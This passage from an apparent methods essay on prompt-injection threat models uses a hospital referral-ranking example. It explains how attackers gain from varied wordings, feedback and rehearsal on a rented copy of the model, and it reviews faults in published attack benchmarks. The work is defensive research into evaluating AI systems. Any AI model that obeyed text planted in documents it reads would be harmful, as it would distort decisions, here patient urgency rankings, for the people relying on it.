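Sending one wording repeatedly is never more likely to succeed at least once than making the same number of independent attempts with the same average success rate. Suppose that 1% of wordings work half the time and the rest never work, which gives an average of 0.5%. Sending one wording 100 times succeeds at least once only 1% of the time, while sending 100 separately chosen wordings raises the chance to 39.4%. The attacker therefore gains more from new wordings than from new copies of the model.

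The competition results suggest that real attacks vary a lot in this way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, even though fewer than one in 50 of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded. In 24 of the 37 scenarios, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on it had been spread evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. Participants chose their own scenarios, so uneven effort explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

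*Decision Hijacking* (2026) tests repetition more directly. It ran the same 510 attacks on the decision model JEV three times, with five calls per attack each time. For 506 of the attacks, JEV chose the attacker's answer equally often in the runs compared. Such close agreement is unlikely unless most attacks worked almost always or almost never.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts on a small open model were close to independent. The model obeyed the planted instruction about half the time, so ten independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Resending a single prompt lowered the estimated chance of at least one success only to 93.6%. That result rests on 24 samples per condition, but it shows that how much an attacker gains from repetition depends on the model and its settings.

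Using different models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents against an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure. The attacker succeeded on an average of 78.79% of tasks across seven target agents, and on 27.73% of tasks it succeeded against all seven. If the agents had failed independently, that share could have been at most 19%.

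Anyone who runs many copies should therefore report how many different texts they tested as well as how many times a model read them. The hospital's copies also face different conditions, such as letter formats or local instructions, which makes their failures less alike.

### Changing one item at a time

Suppose a former colleague in the booking office starts telling the practice which letters reached the top 20. The practice can still change only its letters, so it remains an input-only attacker. Only the feedback item in the threat model changes.

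Feedback lets the practice reuse a wording that works. In the same example, 1% of wordings work half the time. Without reports, the practice tries a new wording in every letter and expects 0.5 successes in 100 letters. With prompt and accurate reports, it can try new wordings until one succeeds, then use that wording in every later letter. It then expects about 11 successes in 100 letters, though it still has a 61% chance of having none.

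Much richer feedback can have a much larger effect. In Chen and colleagues' tests, planted texts used unchanged succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After up to 64 attempts with feedback, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. Their attacker learned which parts of the goal it had missed, received an analysis of everything the agent had done, and could retry from the same starting point. A colleague's report weeks later gives an attacker far less than that, so these figures suggest that the report would help the attacker but don't reliably predict how much.

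The hospital can respond by restricting who sees the rankings and looking for unusual wording that recurs in one practice's letters. It should also check whether the original statement was right to say "none", because patients know their own appointment dates, and a practice that telephones them afterwards would get a rough version of the same reports without inside help.

If the practice has no colleague to help it but finds out which base model the hospital uses and rents it, the staging item changes and the feedback item goes back to "none". The statement already gives the practice the scoring instructions, so it can now build a near copy of the system. It can test thousands of wordings on the copy, using invented letters, and send the hospital only the best one. Limiting how many letters each practice may send would not slow this testing.

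Hou and colleagues provide some evidence of how much rehearsing elsewhere helps an attacker. Their attacker learns from successes and failures on one set of tasks, then gets a single attempt at each new task and no feedback. Its success rates were higher than those of attacks through the same channel without this learning, by 23.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 28.6 on another. The attacker could read the user's instruction for each new task, which is comparable to the practice knowing the scoring instructions. The practice would still not see the week's other letters, and its wording might fail if the hospital has fine-tuned the model.

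The two changes require different tests, and the 0.5% figure fits neither case. The hospital would represent the practice with a colleague by giving testers a small number of delayed reports. It would represent the practice with the rented model by giving them unlimited use of a copy but no results from the live system.

Tighter limits on what an attacker can write can help the hospital. If a nurse reads every letter before the model does, a letter that openly instructs an AI system would probably not get through. A false statement that another doctor has marked the case urgent might still get through, because it looks like something a referral letter would contain. The nurse could catch it by checking with the doctor it names.

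### A claim that testers could refute

"The ranking system is robust to prompt injection" is a weak claim because nobody could show it to be false. If an attack succeeded, the hospital could reply that the attacker had known too much or had tried too often. A better claim includes the threat model and a number:

> From January to June 2027, attacks by a practice will raise the chance that a letter gets a routine case into the top 20 by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with matched letters that contain no attack. The practice controls only its own letters, knows the scoring instructions and defences, can rent the base model and learns no outcomes.

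The comparison matters because the model will sometimes overrate a routine case by mistake. Alpay and Alpay define security for AI agents in much the same way:

| Pr[*bad* | attack] − Pr[*bad* | harmless control] | ≤ *ε*

The outer bars mean the size of the difference, *bad* is the event the defender wants to prevent, and *ε* is the largest increase the claim allows. The inequality must hold for every attacker within stated limits on computing power, so one such attacker who exceeds *ε* refutes it.

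To test the hospital's claim, testers could write 600 letters with different wordings and submit them all before seeing any results. Specialists who don't know which letters contain attacks would judge each case's urgency. If ordinary routine letters almost never reach the top 20, the claim allows about three successes on average. Seven or more would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so the hospital should then withdraw the claim. If no letters succeeded, the testers could be about 95% confident that letters like theirs succeed no more than 0.5% of the time. Better testers might still write more successful letters, so passing the test would not prove the claim.

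The limit on the attacker's success also needs a clear unit. Even a limit of 0.5% per letter allows a practice that uses 100 independent wordings in a year a 39% chance of at least one success. Von Hippel and colleagues similarly distinguish attackers who sometimes succeed from attackers who always do. A hospital worried about a single dangerous delay should state its limit per year.

Some claims can be absolute. Choudhary and colleagues state their guarantee for every untrusted observation their threat model allows, so a single counterexample within that threat model would refute it. Because the hospital's model reads each letter in a separate call, the hospital could promise that no letter changes another letter's score, though it can't promise that a letter has no effect on its own score. Testers could refute the promise by finding one pair of letters where one changes the other's score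 while the model's random settings are held fixed.

If testers refute a claim, the hospital can still find the system's limits. Akhawe and colleagues typically ask how powerful an attacker has to be to defeat a defence, rather than whether the defence is secure. The hospital could take the rented model away from the testers and test again, then take away the scoring instructions, and so on until the attacks stop working. It would then know roughly which secrets the system depends on.

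### Common faults in published threat models

Generous assumptions about the attacker are acceptable if researchers state them. *AutoPI* (2026) gives its attacker the user's task, the result of every attempt and a record of what the agent did. It calls this "deliberately permissive", explains that it aims to find out whether any technique breaks the model, and reports success by number of attempts. *On Task, Off Track* likewise discloses that its attack generator received reference answers from the benchmark. The problems below are harder for a reader to notice or correct.

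- Unexplained feedback. The attacker in *IterInject* (2026) controls one source that an agent reads, such as an email, and doesn't know the user's instruction. Yet this attacker may watch the agent's actions and the results its tools return. Somebody who sends an email to a stranger's assistant would normally see neither.

- Missing staging access. Peng and colleagues present their attack with neutral agents as practical, but their main threat model doesn't mention the attacker's long practice alongside the target.

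- Knowledge of a private request. Hou and colleagues carefully limit their attacker to one attempt without feedback, but let the attacker read the user's instruction before writing the text. A person who plants text on a public page usually has to guess what visitors will ask their assistants to do.

- Different attackers under one name. *WAInjectBench* (2025) compares published attacks on web agents. In some, the attacker is a user who posts on a site, in others the attacker owns the site, and at least one attack requires access to the model's internals. An average success rate over all of them wouldn't describe any real attacker.

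- Attacks that the target never reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out a weakness in WASP, a benchmark where attackers plant text in the description of a software issue. The agent's task was to post a fixed comment, which it could do without reading the description. The researchers changed the task so that the right comment depended on what the description said.

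- Averages that leave out failures. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports how many emails teams sent to an AI assistant before their first success, with averages from 89 to 506 depending on the defence. These figures include only teams that eventually succeeded, so they understate the effort a typical team would need. They also varied enormously between teams.

- Unequal comparisons. In their *SoK*, Suya and colleagues found a paper that claimed to beat an older attack on image classifiers. When they gave the older attack surrogate models to work with as well, the claim no longer held.

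- A break-in among the inputs. Munirathinam describes an attacker who uses normal user channels, but also lets that attacker alter tool replies by breaking into a supplier.

- Ordinary features left out of the model. An earlier study had used a formal checking tool to conclude that a certain defence for websites was secure. Its model didn't include redirects, which send a visitor's browser from one site to another. Akhawe and colleagues added them, and the same tool found an attack.
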